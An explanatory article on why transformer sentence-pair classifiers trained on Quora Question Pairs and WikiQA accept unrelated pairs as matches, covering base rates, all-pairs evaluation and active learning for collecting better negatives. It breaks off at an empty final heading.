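# Confident false positives in sentence-pair models: unrelated questions and answer-type matching

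## Sentence-pair classifiers, their data and their scores

A sentence-pair classifier is a machine-learning model that takes two texts and outputs the probability that a given relation holds between them, such as "these two questions mean the same" or "this sentence answers this question". Question-and-answer websites can use these models to merge repeated questions, and search systems use them to reorder results so that the most useful passages come first. Since about 2019, most have been transformers, a family of neural networks. Developers first train them on large amounts of general text and then fine-tune them on labelled pairs.

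These models do well on the usual benchmarks, but some give very high probabilities to pairs with no real connection, such as two questions on different subjects, or a question and a sentence that merely contains the right kind of answer. A confident false positive is a non-matching pair that the model scores above a strict threshold, alongside the true matches it scores highest. The harm from these errors depends on how rare true matches are where people use the model, which benchmark data do not reliably indicate.

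### Two tasks

Duplicate-question detection is the task of deciding whether two questions have the same meaning. Quora, a question-and-answer website, wants a single page for each logically distinct question, so "What is the most populous state in the USA?" belongs on the same page as "Which state in the United States has the most people?" *Quora Duplicate Questions*, a documentation page for the widely used Python library Sentence Transformers, gives "What do apples consist of?" and "What are in Apple devices?" as an example of a pair that does not match. The model on that page assigns this pair a probability of 0.00056 of being duplicates.

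In answer selection, one text is a question and the other is a sentence that may or may not answer it. Sentence Transformers' *Pretrained Models*, another page of the same documentation, uses the example "How many people live in Berlin?" A sentence giving Berlin's registered population scores 0.9998, while one about the same city's museums scores 0.013.

### How the two main datasets came about

Much of the evidence on confident false positives comes from two datasets, and in both, how people chose the non-matching pairs matters a good deal.

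Quora released Quora Question Pairs (QQP) in 2017, with over 400,000 pairs of questions, each labeled as duplicate or not. Quora said its first sampling method had produced far more duplicates than non-duplicates, so it added negatives (pairs that do not match). Some of them came from "related questions", which share a topic but differ in meaning. Quora also warned that the dataset should not be treated as representative of the questions people ask on the site. *GLUE* (2018), a suite of language-understanding tests that includes QQP, reports that 63% of the pairs are negatives.

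These negatives can be very close to each other in wording. In the copy on Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, "What makes you sad about India?" is a non-duplicate of "What does not make you sad about India?" Another negative pairs a question about the security of PayPal details in Google Wallet with one about cancelling a PayPal wallet on Google. One of the looser pairs combines a question about people born with the heart on the right side with one about lab rats, but both contain the phrase "medical research".

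Yang, Yih and Meek (2015, *WIKIQA*) built WikiQA, a dataset for answer selection, from Bing search logs. They took question-like queries that at least five users had typed and that had led to clicks on Wikipedia, and linked each one to a clicked page. Only the sentences of that page's summary were candidate answers. Three crowdworkers judged each question, first deciding whether the summary answered it and then marking the sentences that did so on their own. For "Who wrote second Corinthians?", the sentence naming Paul and Timothy is an answer, but the one describing the letter as the eighth book of the New Testament is not. The dataset has 3,047 questions and 29,258 sentences, of which 1,473, or about 5%, are answers. Yang and colleagues kept the 1,805 questions that had no answer among their candidates, because a working system also has to recognise when no candidate is an answer.

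Neither dataset therefore contains many plainly unrelated pairs. A question about Corinthians never appears in WikiQA beside a sentence about glaciers. This is because labelling random pairs is impractical. Mussmann, Jia and Liang (2020) pointed out in *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks* that if one pair in 10,000 matches, an annotator labelling pairs at random has to go through 10,000 of them, on average, to find one match. They also showed that the labels leave out most possible pairs. The questions they set aside from QQP for testing form about 8.5 billion possible pairs, of which Quora had marked 60,575 as non-duplicates. The WikiQA test questions and the dataset's sentences form about 17 million pairs, of which 5,872 are labelled negatives.

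Practitioners call a non-matching pair a hard negative if it was chosen because its texts look alike, and a random negative if it was drawn at random, in which case the texts are usually unrelated. Hugging Face's *Training and Finetuning Reranker Models with Sentence Transformers v4* (2025) illustrates the difference with the query "Where was Apple founded?" The hard negative is a sentence on the origin of the Fuji apple, and the unrelated one is a sentence about a bridge in Arkansas. The bridge sentence names several places, which is the type of answer a "where" question calls for, so it is perhaps less easy than it looks. Most of the negatives in QQP and WikiQA are hard in the sense that they share a topic with the question, though no one picked them to fool a particular model.

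Selection of this kind can also create shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label in the training data but are not the relation the model is meant to detect. Shared words are a familiar candidate. An older answer-selection dataset included only sentences that shared at least one content word with the question, and Yang and colleagues worried that this made the task too easy and inflated the results of word-matching systems. In WikiQA, by contrast, a fifth of the answers share no content word with their question. A shortcut can also lie outside the text. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019) showed in *Selection Bias Explorations and Debias Methods for Natural Language Sentence Matching Datasets* that the number of times each question occurs in QQP helps to predict the label. Test data from the same source will usually contain the same shortcut, so a model that relies on it can score very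 well on the test.

### Cross-encoders and bi-encoders

Most sentence-pair classifiers use one of two designs. One is the cross-encoder, which takes both texts joined into one input and outputs one score for the pair. As *Poly-encoders* (Humeau, Shuster and colleagues, 2019) describes, a transformer processes the joined text, so the representation of each word can draw on every word of the other text. The model then takes the first output vector as a summary of the pair, and a final layer reduces it to the score.

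A bi-encoder turns each text into a vector separately and scores the pair by how close the vectors are, typically with a dot product or the cosine of the angle between them. Comparing the texts only at that last step makes it somewhat less accurate than a cross-encoder. When picking the right reply in a dialogue from 20 candidates, Humeau and colleagues' cross-encoder chose correctly 84.8% of the time and their bi-encoder 81.7%.

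A bi-encoder is faster because it can compute each text's vector once and store it. In *Sentence-BERT*, Reimers and Gurevych (2019) worked out how long it would take to find the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences. A cross-encoder built on BERT, then the standard transformer, has to process 49,995,000 pairs, which took about 65 hours on one graphics processor of that period. A bi-encoder needs 10,000 passes through the network, which take about five seconds, and the comparisons add negligible time. Hardware has improved since then, but the number of pairs still grows with the square of the number of texts.

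Search systems usually combine the two. A bi-encoder or another fast method fetches some candidates, and a model called a reranker rescores them and puts them in order. Most of these rerankers are cross-encoders. If the first stage works well, it keeps many unrelated pairs from reaching the cross-encoder.

Bi-encoders can also train on many more negatives than cross-encoders can. A bi-encoder can use the other texts in the same batch as random negatives with almost no extra computation, because their vectors already exist. Humeau and colleagues used up to 511 of them per example, and accuracy on the dialogue task rose from 81.0% with 31 negatives to 83.3% with 511. A cross-encoder has to process every additional pair from scratch. Humeau and colleagues gave their cross-encoder 15 to 19 negatives per example on the dialogue tasks, and a cross-encoder fine-tuned on QQP in the ordinary way trains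 only on the negatives that Quora supplied.

### From a score to a probability

The number that comes out of a cross-encoder can be any real number. To turn a raw score *s* into a probability, developers apply the sigmoid function:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A raw score of 0 becomes a probability of 0.5, large positive scores approach 1 and large negative scores approach 0. According to Sentence Transformers, the raw scores of the library's search rerankers run from roughly −10 to 10. These correspond to probabilities from about 0.00005 to 0.99995.

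The sigmoid guarantees a value between 0 and 1, but not a correct one. The training objective gives the output its meaning as a probability. For QQP, this objective is normally binary cross-entropy, which assigns a penalty of −log p to a pair that matches and −log(1 − p) to a pair that does not. If the model cannot tell a group of training pairs apart and has to give them all the same p, the average penalty is smallest when p equals the share of that group that matches. The model is thus estimating a frequency in the training data, which depends on how the data set was assembled.

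Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, writes this dependence as a sum. The log-odds that a pair x matches are

log [p(match | x) / p(no match | x)] = log [p(x | match) / p(x | no match)] + log (matches / non-matches in training)

The first term on the right is the evidence in the pair itself, and the second is the training mix, which in QQP is 37 matches to 63 non-matches. If a well-calibrated QQP model gives a pair a probability of 0.99, but only one pair in 10,000 matches in actual use, replacing 37/63 with 1/9,999 lowers the probability to about 1.7%.

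This is an application of Bayes' rule, and *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) recommends it for medical models trained on data that over-represents a rare condition. It holds only if matches and non-matches each look the same in training as in use. That is doubtful for QQP, because the training negatives are near misses, while most pairs in use are unrelated. Unrelated pairs should be easier to reject, so the 1.7% figure describes a case where only the proportions of matches and non-matches change.

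Some measurements of the effect come from outside language processing. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) trained tree-based models on tabular data, discarding negatives until the classes were equal. On a dataset with 24% positives, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies rose from 0.022 to 0.123. On a dataset with 70 negatives for each positive, it rose from 0.008 to 0.395, but Liu traced most of that increase to the small size of the remaining training set, about 50 examples.

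However, the training mix cannot fully explain confident false positives, in which an unrelated pair scores above a true match. The mix adds a constant to the log-odds, so it shifts every score by the same amount and, as Williams notes, does not change the order of the pairs. A distorted mix can make all of a model's probabilities too high, but it cannot by itself cause this error.

### Precision, recall and the base rate

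Precision is the share of the pairs a model accepts that really match. Recall is the share of all matching pairs that it accepts. Raising the threshold for acceptance normally lowers recall and, if the scores are any good, raises precision. Average precision sums up the whole trade-off as the area under the precision-recall curve. To compute it, one moves the threshold down through the scores and adds up the precision at each step, weighted by the gain in recall:

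AP = Σ (R_i − R_(i−1)) · P_i

Errors at the top of the ranking lower average precision the most. If there are two matching pairs and both rank above all the others, average precision is 1. If one unrelated pair scores higher than both, precision is 1/2 at the first match and 2/3 at the second, so average precision drops to 0.58.

Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of pairs that truly match in the data on which people use the model. Write π for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate, meaning the share of non-matching pairs that the model accepts. Out of N pairs, πN match and the model accepts πrN of those. The other (1 − π)N do not match, and it accepts (1 − π)fN of them. Hence

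precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

The table applies this to an imaginary classifier with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%.

| Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|
| 37% (the QQP benchmark) | 82% |
| 1% | 7.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.08% |
| 1 in 190,000 (all pairs of QQP test questions) | 0.004% |

A real model should do better than the lower rows, because its false-positive rate should fall sharply when most of the negatives are unrelated pairs. Measuring how much it falls requires a test on such pairs.

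Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is not very useful here. Suppose one pair in 10,000 matches. A model that finds the match and also accepts one wrong pair has a precision of 50%, yet 9,999 of its 10,000 decisions are correct. Mussmann and colleagues use the same case to show that even 50% precision requires 99.99% accuracy. This holds at any recall, because at 50% precision there is one false positive for every match found. False positives and missed matches therefore add up to the total number of matches, and accuracy is exactly 1 − π, where π is the share of pairs that match. A model that rejected every pair would have the same accuracy but find no matches.

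For the same reason, average precisions are comparable only if the base rates are similar. Sentence Transformers lists QQP cross-encoders with average precisions of 87% to 88% on an ordinary development set, whereas the best model that Mussmann and colleagues trained on QQP reached 2.4% on all pairs of test questions. Only 43,413 of those 8.5 billion pairs match. To find a fifth of the matching pairs at 50% precision, a model can accept only about 8,700 non-matching pairs, or roughly one in a million.

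## Unrelated pairs accepted as matches: the 2020 test on all pairs

Standard test sets contain so few unrelated pairs that Mussmann and colleagues built their own test set in 2020. They trained four cross-encoders in the usual way, then tested each one on pairs like those in the training data and on every possible pairing of the test texts (an all-pairs evaluation). The models did well on pairs like those in the training data. On all pairs, even at a threshold strict enough to miss four out of five matches, more than 93% of the pairs they accepted were wrong according to the labels used.

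### Building the test sets

In the usual QQP split, the same question can appear in both the training and the test data, with different partners. Mussmann and colleagues divided the questions instead of the pairs. If Quora had paired two questions, as duplicates or non-duplicates, both went into the same part. The test part has roughly 130,000 questions, which form 8.5 billion pairs.

Quora had labelled only a tiny fraction of these pairs, so Mussmann and colleagues filled in the rest by rule. If Quora had marked A as a duplicate of B, and B as a duplicate of C, they counted A and C as duplicates too. This raised the number of matching pairs in the whole dataset from 149,263 to 228,548, of which 43,413 are in the test part. They counted every other pair as a non-match. Labels assigned this way, without anyone reading the pairs, are called imputed. Some are bound to be wrong, since Quora never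 searched its questions for every duplicate.

The WikiQA test keeps the original split of the questions and pairs each of the 633 test questions with every sentence in the dataset, for about 17 million pairs. Only the 293 sentences that crowdworkers had marked as answers count as matches, or one pair in 57,000. Each sentence is preceded by the title of its Wikipedia article, which shows what a sentence beginning with "It" is about. Jia's doctoral thesis, *Building Robust Natural Language Processing Systems* (2020), covers the same experiment and makes clear that the training and test sets share one pool of sentences. Only the questions are new at test time, so unfamiliar sentences cannot have caused the errors on WikiQA.

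Testing on all pairs also removes the shortcut that Zhang and colleagues had found in QQP. Every question occurs equally often in an all-pairs test set, so a question's frequency carries no information about the label.

### Estimating the number of false positives

The true matches above a given threshold are easy to count, because there are only 43,413 matching pairs to score. There are too many non-matching pairs to score them all. At the speed Reimers and Gurevych reported for a BERT cross-encoder, a single model would take about 15 months to score 8.5 billion pairs.

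The obvious alternative is to score a random sample of the non-matching pairs, count the false positives in it and scale up. The result is correct on average, but if errors are rare, any single estimate can be far off. Mussmann and colleagues give an example with 10 billion non-matching pairs and a model that wrongly accepts one in a million, which makes 10,000 false positives in total. A random sample of a million pairs will contain one of them on average, but the chance that it contains none is

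(1 − 1/10⁶)^(10⁶) ≈ 1/e ≈ 0.37

In that case the estimate is zero and the model appears to make no false positive errors. There is another 37% chance that the sample contains exactly one false positive, which makes the estimate correct. In the remaining 26% of cases the sample contains two or more, and the estimate is at least twice the true number.

The same difficulty arises wherever the items that matter are rare. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, work it out for recall. To estimate a recall of r with a standard error of w from randomly drawn items, one has to label about

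N = r(1 − r) / (w²ε)

items, where ε is the share of positives. At the base rate of the QQP test set, estimating a recall of 20% to within two percentage points would take about 76 million labelled pairs, because only about 400 of them would be matches. Accuracy has no ε in its formula, so it is much cheaper to estimate. In the QQP test the matches are known in advance and recall is not a problem. The rare items are the false positives.

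The noise in a random sample depends on the model. If a model wrongly accepts one pair in 35,000, about the best that any of the four cross-encoders managed on QQP, a random sample of 10 million pairs will contain nearly 300 errors, enough for a reasonable estimate. A model with 50% precision at the same recall would produce only about ten errors in the sample, and the standard error would be around a third of the estimate. Average precision is even harder to estimate because it also depends on the very top of the ranking, where there are fewer errors to count. An imprecise count can carry over into the precision figure almost in full. In *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020) prove that the uncertainty in precision can equal but not exceed the larger of the relative uncertainties in recall and the false-positive rate.

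Mussmann and colleagues dealt with this by importance sampling, which means looking hardest where errors are likely and then weighting the counts to correct for the uneven search. They turned every text into a vector with a version of BERT that had not been fine-tuned, and listed the pairs with the closest vectors. Texts with close vectors tend to look alike, so they expected more false positives among these "nearby" pairs. There are 12.8 million nearby non-matches in the QQP test set, few enough to score them all. For the rest they relied on a random sample, and the code that Mussmann and colleagues released draws 10 million pairs for it. The estimate is then

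FP ≈ FP_nearby + (M / m) · FP_sample

where M is the number of non-matching pairs outside the nearby set, about 8.49 billion, and m is the size of the sample. With 10 million sampled pairs, each error in the sample stands for about 850 errors in the full set. Suppose a model makes 30,000 errors on the nearby pairs and 200 on the sample. The estimate is 30,000 + 200 × 850, or about 200,000 false positives. Only the part that comes from the sample is subject to sampling noise. In Marchant and Rubinstein's own method, which they designed for cases where every label costs money, the sampling weights change as new labels come in, whereas here they stay fixed.

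### Results for four cross-encoders

The four models are BERT and three later transformers, XLNet, RoBERTa and ALBERT, all in their smaller "base" versions. They were among the strongest available in 2020, but much larger models have since replaced them. Mussmann and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the labelled training pairs, 257,421 for QQP and 20,360 for WikiQA. They chose the number of passes over the training data that maximised RoBERTa's average precision on all pairs in the development set, so any bias from this choice would favour better results on the all-pairs test. All figures are averages over three training runs.

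The benchmark-style test on QQP used the 43,413 matching pairs and the 60,575 pairs that Quora marked as non-duplicates. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

| QQP | BERT | XLNet | RoBERTa | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, balanced | 82.5% | 83.0% | 84.4% | 79.6% |
| F1, balanced | 77.3% | 77.9% | 80.2% | 73.0% |
| Precision at 20% recall, all pairs | 3.0% | 1.7% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
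| Average precision, all pairs | 2.4% | 1.4% | 2.0% | 1.9% |

The best F1 on the balanced pairs is 80.2%, while on all pairs no model exceeds 3.5% precision at 20% recall. Even the balanced figures are low for the time, when accuracies on the GLUE version of QQP were in the low 90s. Mussmann and colleagues attribute this to their smaller training set, the larger share of matches in their test set, and their new split, in which no test question appears in training. Their RoBERTa code reached 91.5% on the GLUE split, so a faulty implementation is unlikely to be the cause.

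The usual metric on WikiQA is mean average precision, which measures how well a model ranks the sentences of the one article that belongs to each question. It excludes questions whose candidates do not include both an answer and a non-answer. The second row of the table gives the F1 over all questions, including those without an answer. Yang and colleagues had wanted people to report this F1, but most later papers did not.

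| WikiQA | BERT | XLNet | RoBERTa | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean average precision, own article | 79.9% | 80.5% | 84.6% | 78.2% |
| F1, all questions, own article | 45.9% | 46.7% | 53.6% | 41.8% |
| Precision at 20% recall, all pairs | 6.5% | 1.0% | 3.4% | 0.7% |
| Average precision, all pairs | 2.4% | 1.0% | 2.3% | 0.9% |

RoBERTa's 84.6% beat the previous best published result without extra question-answering data, 83.6%. Its F1 is already much lower when the test includes questions that have no answer. When the candidates come from the whole dataset, only about one in 30 of the sentences it accepts is an answer.

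RoBERTa ranks first on every benchmark measure. On all pairs, however, BERT has the highest average precision in both datasets, and ALBERT, which is last on the balanced QQP pairs, has the highest precision at 20% recall. Brabec and colleagues show that two classifiers can switch ranks when the base rate changes, but the switches here may be largely due to chance. The best single run on the QQP development set had a precision of 8.2% at 20% recall, more than twice the highest test average. The development set has a somewhat higher base rate, but that alone is unlikely to explain the gap, so results probably vary a good deal between training runs.

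At 20% recall, the model finds about 8,700 of the 43,413 matching QQP pairs. If these make up 3.5% of what it accepts, it accepts about 248,000 pairs, and about 240,000 of them are false positives. This is one false positive for every 35,000 pairs in the test set. Reaching 50% precision would require cutting false positives by a factor of about 28, to one per million pairs. XLNet, with 1.7% precision, accepts around half a million wrong pairs. On WikiQA, BERT finds 59 answers at the same recall and accepts about 840 wrong sentences, or one per 20,000 pairs.

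### How much the base rate explains

These models reject almost all unrelated pairs, and one false positive in 35,000 pairs is a low error rate. At that rate, a model would accept about two of the 60,575 non-duplicates in the balanced QQP test along with its 8,700 true matches, for a precision of 99.98%. Over 8.5 billion pairs, the same error rate and recall give a precision of 3.5%. ALBERT still does nearly 7,000 times better than a random ranking, whose precision would equal the base rate of about 0.0005%.

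Jia compares the task to that of a search engine, which must score the right page above every other page on the web. A random page is nearly always easy to reject, but with so many pages, even a tiny error rate can place many wrong pages above the right one. Jia calls the negatives that are hardest for a model a type of "naturally occurring adversarial example", while admitting that the analogy is loose. Adversarial examples are usually inputs that someone has altered to fool a model, whereas these pairs are unaltered and turn up because the pool is so large.

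Rates of this kind are rarely checked against reality, but Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) were able to check them in a finance case in *Prevalence Determines Precision*. They ran one detector, which looks for sudden price moves that might signal an official economic announcement, on three sets of dates for which they knew the real announcements. Precision was 100% where every date had an announcement, 91% where 82% did, and 18.3% where only about 10% did. Averaging the first two results would predict 95.5% for the third set, while the precision formula, which takes the base rate into account, gives 17.7%. The detector accepted about 36% of the windows without an announcement, a flaw that cannot show up in a test where every date has one.

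Tests on curated question pairs can still make a system look more accurate than it is. In *TweakLLM*, Cheema, Aamir and colleagues (2025) studied caches that save a language model's answers and reuse them for similar questions. In the older design they tested, a bi-encoder finds similar stored questions and a cross-encoder for duplicate questions picks the best one. On Quora's labelled pairs, with a very strict similarity threshold, about 97% of the reused answers belonged to true duplicates, at a recall of about 20%. At a looser threshold of 0.70, about 10% of the reused answers were wrong. Cheema and colleagues considered even a 3% error rate too high for real use. On all pairs, ALBERT reached a precision of 3.5% at the same 20% recall. The systems differ too much for a direct comparison, but the labelled pairs leave out most of the opportunities for error.

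Brabec and colleagues recommend measuring recall and the false-positive rate on whatever test set gives the most reliable figures, then using the formula to compute precision at the base rate of interest. This works only if the non-matching items are of the same kind in the test and in use. The method fails for QQP because Quora's non-duplicates are mostly near misses. RoBERTa's accuracy and F1 on the balanced pairs imply that it accepted about 9% of the non-duplicates at its ordinary threshold. At that rate, it would wrongly accept nearly 800 million of all 8.5 billion pairs. The real number should be far lower, but the balanced test cannot show how much lower.

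Rarity therefore makes precision very sensitive to errors, but it does not limit how high precision can be. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of an uncommon heart condition, points out that a perfect ranking has an average precision of 1 at any base rate. Mussmann and colleagues themselves reached 32.5% on the same QQP test set with different training pairs and a bi-encoder. The base rate explains why one error in 35,000 pairs is too many, but not why these particular pairs score higher than true duplicates.

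### The five published examples

Mussmann and colleagues list five false positives from their BERT cross-encoders, three from QQP and two from WikiQA. All five scored above the threshold for 20% recall, so each ranks above about 80% of the true matches. The paper gives no probabilities for them, so this is the only sense in which they are known to be "confident".

One QQP pair is "How do I overcome seasonal affective disorder?" and "How do I solve puberty problem?" Both questions begin with "How do I", followed by a verb for getting rid of something and a personal health problem. The problems are otherwise unrelated, and an answer to one question would not answer the other.

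The strangest of the five pairs is "What will 10000 A.D be like?" and "Does not introduction of new Rs.2000 notes ease carrying black money in future?" The writer of the second question is asking whether India's 2,000-rupee banknote will make it easier to carry undeclared cash. The questions seem to share only a large round number and a reference to the future. They also differ in form, since the first is open-ended and the second is a yes-or-no question.

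The third pair is "Can a person with no Coding knowledge learn Machine learning?" and "How do I learn Natural Language Processing?" This mistake is more understandable because both people want to learn a branch of artificial intelligence, and the two fields overlap. But one asks whether someone who can't program can learn the subject, and the other asks how to learn it. Mussmann and colleagues describe this pair as somewhat related and the other two QQP pairs as unrelated.

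For the WikiQA question "where does limestone form?", the model accepted a sentence that defines a glacier cave as one "formed within the ice of a glacier". The sentence says where something forms and, like the question, is about geology, but it does not mention limestone. For "what is gravy made of?", the model accepted a sentence from the article on amaretto, an Italian liqueur, which says that the drink has "a base of apricot pits or almonds". This would be a good answer to a question about amaretto. The article title comes at the start of the sentence, so the model's input included the information needed to identify the wrong subject.

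Mussmann and colleagues conclude that WikiQA models often accept a sentence if it contains something of the same type as the answer, such as a place or an ingredient, even if the sentence is otherwise unrelated to the question. Both examples fit that description, but they also repeat a word from the question in the same or a similar form ("form" and "formed", "made" and "made") and stay within its general subject. The model may have relied on any or all of these cues. Separating them requires changing the answer type while keeping the other words the same, as later tests of answer-type cues do. The examples also don't show how common each kind of error is, since the authors picked them and report no counts by type.

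### Checking the labels by hand

All the precision figures depend on the imputed labels. If many of the apparent false positives were duplicates that Quora had missed, the models' true precision would be higher than reported. Mussmann and colleagues therefore took the best QQP run on the development set, which had 8.2% precision at 20% recall, and labelled a sample of its apparent errors, 50 from the nearby pairs and 50 from the randomly drawn pairs. The model was wrong in 72% of the nearby cases and 92% of the random ones, and the rest were real duplicates.

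With these shares, they raised their estimate of the precision from 8.2% to 9.5%. This correction is cautious, because their formula removes the newly found duplicates from the false positives without adding them to the true positives. By their figures, the run accepted about 148,000 pairs, including about 12,000 known duplicates and some 20,000 that the labels had missed. If both groups count as correct, the precision is about 22%. The recall would then no longer be 20%, because the number of unlabelled duplicates that the model missed is unknown. On either count, the large majority of the accepted pairs are wrong.

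The size of the correction, from 8.2% to 9.5%, also shows where the errors were. It implies that about 85% of all the apparent false positives were real. Since the figure was 72% for nearby pairs and 92% for the others, about a third of the apparent false positives must have been in the nearby set and two thirds outside it. The nearby pairs make up only 0.15% of the development set, so the model was much more likely to make an error on each of them, about one in 280 compared with one in 100,000 elsewhere. Most of the errors were still among the other pairs because there are so many more of them. Some of these other pairs will share a topic, since the nearby set contains only the closest vectors.

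With only fifty labels per group, the 92% could plausibly be anything from about 81% to 97%, and the 72% anything from about 58% to 83%. The check also covers only one run, the best one. Runs with lower precision accept more pairs for the same number of known matches, so the share of missed duplicates among their apparent errors could differ. Mussmann and colleagues did no such check for WikiQA, where they had seen fewer borderline cases. A sentence from an unrelated article can occasionally answer a question by accident, but this would have to happen hundreds of times among the 17 million pairs to change the result much.

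## The view that training data leave out unrelated pairs

Mussmann and colleagues attribute these errors to the training data. QQP and WikiQA contain many near misses but few plainly unrelated pairs, so a model has few examples from which to learn to reject unrelated ones. To address this, they used a bi-encoder to select new pairs for labeling over several rounds. Its average precision on all pairs rose to 32.5% on QQP and 20.1% on WikiQA, compared with 15.4% and 2.2% with the original data. The results support the view that the negatives are at fault, but the most useful negatives were pairs that the model scored as similar, rather than ordinary unrelated pairs.

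### Why missing pairs could cause confident errors

Training adjusts a model to lower its total penalty on the labelled pairs. A kind of pair that never occurs among them adds nothing to this total, whatever score the model gives it. Two models can therefore do equally well in training but score unrelated pairs differently, and training does not favour the one that rejects them. The QQP training data include only about one in 290,000 of the non-matching pairs that the training questions can form, and the WikiQA training data about one in 2,900.

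Training data that leave out unrelated pairs would let a model learn, for example, to accept two questions unless some detail conflicts, such as an added "not" or a different product name. This rule would work quite well on Quora's near misses. But the question about the year 10000 and the one about 2,000-rupee notes share no subject on which their details could conflict, so the model might confidently accept them. No one has shown that the models use this rule.

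Zhang and colleagues proposed reweighting the pairs in QQP to cancel the shortcut they found in how often each question occurs. Mussmann and colleagues reply that no weighting can make up for a type of negative that is absent from the data.

Taken literally, though, the view predicts more errors than ALBERT made. The model was trained on hardly any unrelated pairs, yet it wrongly accepted only about one non-matching pair in 35,000. It must have learned to reject nearly all the others from its earlier training on general text or from the near misses. A more defensible version is that the model handles most unrelated pairs correctly by generalising, but nothing in its training corrects the exceptions.

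Adding random pairs to the training data is an inefficient way to correct these false positives. Mussmann and colleagues limited themselves to labeling 232,100 pairs for QQP. At ALBERT's error rate, that many random pairs would include only about seven of the model's mistakes.

### Letting the model choose the pairs

Active learning means collecting training data in rounds, with a model trained on the labels so far choosing what people should label next. Mussmann and colleagues used a bi-encoder because its design makes it possible to search billions of pairs. It feeds a single number, the cosine similarity of the two BERT vectors, into a logistic regression:

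p(match) = σ(w · cos(x₁, x₂) + b)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, and w and b are numbers that the model learns. Because w is always positive, pairs with a higher cosine always get a higher probability. For example, if w were 20 and b were −16, cosines of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 would give probabilities of 0.02, 0.5 and 0.88.

The first batch of pairs, called the seed set, has to come from another source because there is no trained model yet. Mussmann and colleagues took the 2,048 pairs whose BERT vectors were closest before any fine-tuning, looked up their labels, and trained the bi-encoder on the labeled pairs.

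The next step is to find more pairs to label. Scoring all 38 billion pairs of QQP training questions one by one would take too long. When matches are common, it is enough to score a small random subset and pick from that, but when matches are this rare, such a subset is unlikely to contain any pairs with uncertain predictions. Almost all pairs are non-matches with a very low predicted probability of matching, so the uncertain pairs are among those with the highest probabilities. By the formula above, these are the pairs with the closest vectors. The model computes one vector for each of the roughly 276,000 training questions, and Faiss, a software library for fast vector search, finds the 1,000 nearest neighbours of each. For WikiQA, Mussmann and colleagues used the 100 nearest sentences to each question.

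They tried two ways of choosing from these candidates. Uncertainty sampling picks the pairs with probabilities closest to 0.5, where labels help most in setting the boundary between matches and non-matches. Adaptive retrieval picks the pairs with the highest probabilities. If the model is good, most of these pairs should be matches, and any non-match among them is a confident false positive, which goes into the training data with the correct label.

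After each round, the bi-encoder trains again on everything collected so far. A last step refits only w and b, keeping the vectors fixed, so that a probability of 0.5 better reflects real doubt. Each batch is 1.5 times the size of the previous one, so that fewer labels go to pairs chosen by a poor early model. QQP had ten rounds, with 78,732 pairs in the last one and 232,100 in total. WikiQA, which is much smaller, had four rounds and 16,640 pairs. Both totals are slightly below the size of the original training data. A full run on QQP took about nine hours on one graphics processor.

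### Results by source of data

For comparison, Mussmann and colleagues trained the same bi-encoder on several other sets of pairs. Random sampling draws pairs from the whole pool. Static retrieval takes the pairs that BERT rates closest before fine-tuning, as for the seed set, but uses the whole budget at once. Stratified sampling draws matches and non-matches separately at random, so they could set the number of each. The table gives the number of matches in each training set and the average precision on all pairs of test texts, as a mean of three runs.

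| Training data | QQP: matches | QQP: average precision | WikiQA: matches | WikiQA: average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 1 | 2.8% | 1 | 1.3% |
| Original data | 124,625 | 15.4% | 1,040 | 2.2% |
| Static retrieval | 16,422 | 25.1% | 169 | 8.2% |
| Stratified, same numbers as uncertainty sampling | 87,594 | 19.0% | 742 | 8.5% |
| Stratified, all matches | 124,625 | 22.2% | 1,040 | 9.1% |
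| Adaptive retrieval | 103,181 | 32.4% | 757 | 15.1% |
| Uncertainty sampling | 87,594 | 32.5% | 742 | 20.1% |

The original data contain every known match among the training texts, so a shortage of matches cannot explain the poor result with them. Static retrieval found only 13% of the QQP matches but did much better. Adaptive retrieval found more matches than uncertainty sampling in both datasets, but was no better on QQP and five points worse on WikiQA.

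The stratified sets test this view most directly. The set with all matches differs from the original data mainly in its negatives, which are random pairs instead of near misses. This change raised average precision from 15.4% to 22.2% on QQP and from 2.2% to 9.1% on WikiQA. Ordinary unrelated pairs are therefore useful for training, which is consistent with the view.

Uncertainty sampling beat the stratified set by another 10 points on QQP and 11 on WikiQA, with fewer matches. The stratified set included every match that uncertainty sampling found, so Mussmann and colleagues conclude that its advantage must come from more informative negatives. Nobody could use stratified sampling to collect data in practice, because drawing at random from all the matches requires knowing them in advance.

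The success of static retrieval also helps narrow down which negatives were missing. Its non-matches, more than 200,000 on QQP, are the pairs with the closest BERT vectors, so they are hard negatives. Quora's negatives are hard too, but Quora chose many of them because the two questions had related topics. Static retrieval may also pick up pairs with similar phrasing but different subjects, such as the questions about overcoming seasonal affective disorder and solving a "puberty problem". This would explain why its negatives worked so much better than Quora's, but Mussmann and colleagues did not sort the negatives by type, so this is a guess.

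Choosing pairs in rounds also needed fewer labels. On the QQP development set, static retrieval reached an average precision of 21.9% with its full budget of 232,100 pairs. Uncertainty sampling reached 22.6% after four rounds with 16,640 pairs, about one fourteenth as many. Static retrieval finds fewer matches over time because it soon runs out of duplicates to which the untrained model gives similar vectors. Under active learning, the vectors improve after each round, so retrieval can find other duplicates.

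Mussmann and colleagues also tried starting uncertainty sampling from the original QQP data instead of the nearest neighbours. At first, almost all the pairs the model scored near 50% were non-matches. They attribute this to the large share of matches in the original data, which makes the model's probabilities too high. The new labels gradually corrected this, and the final average precision was about the same as with the usual seed set.

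### What remained wrong

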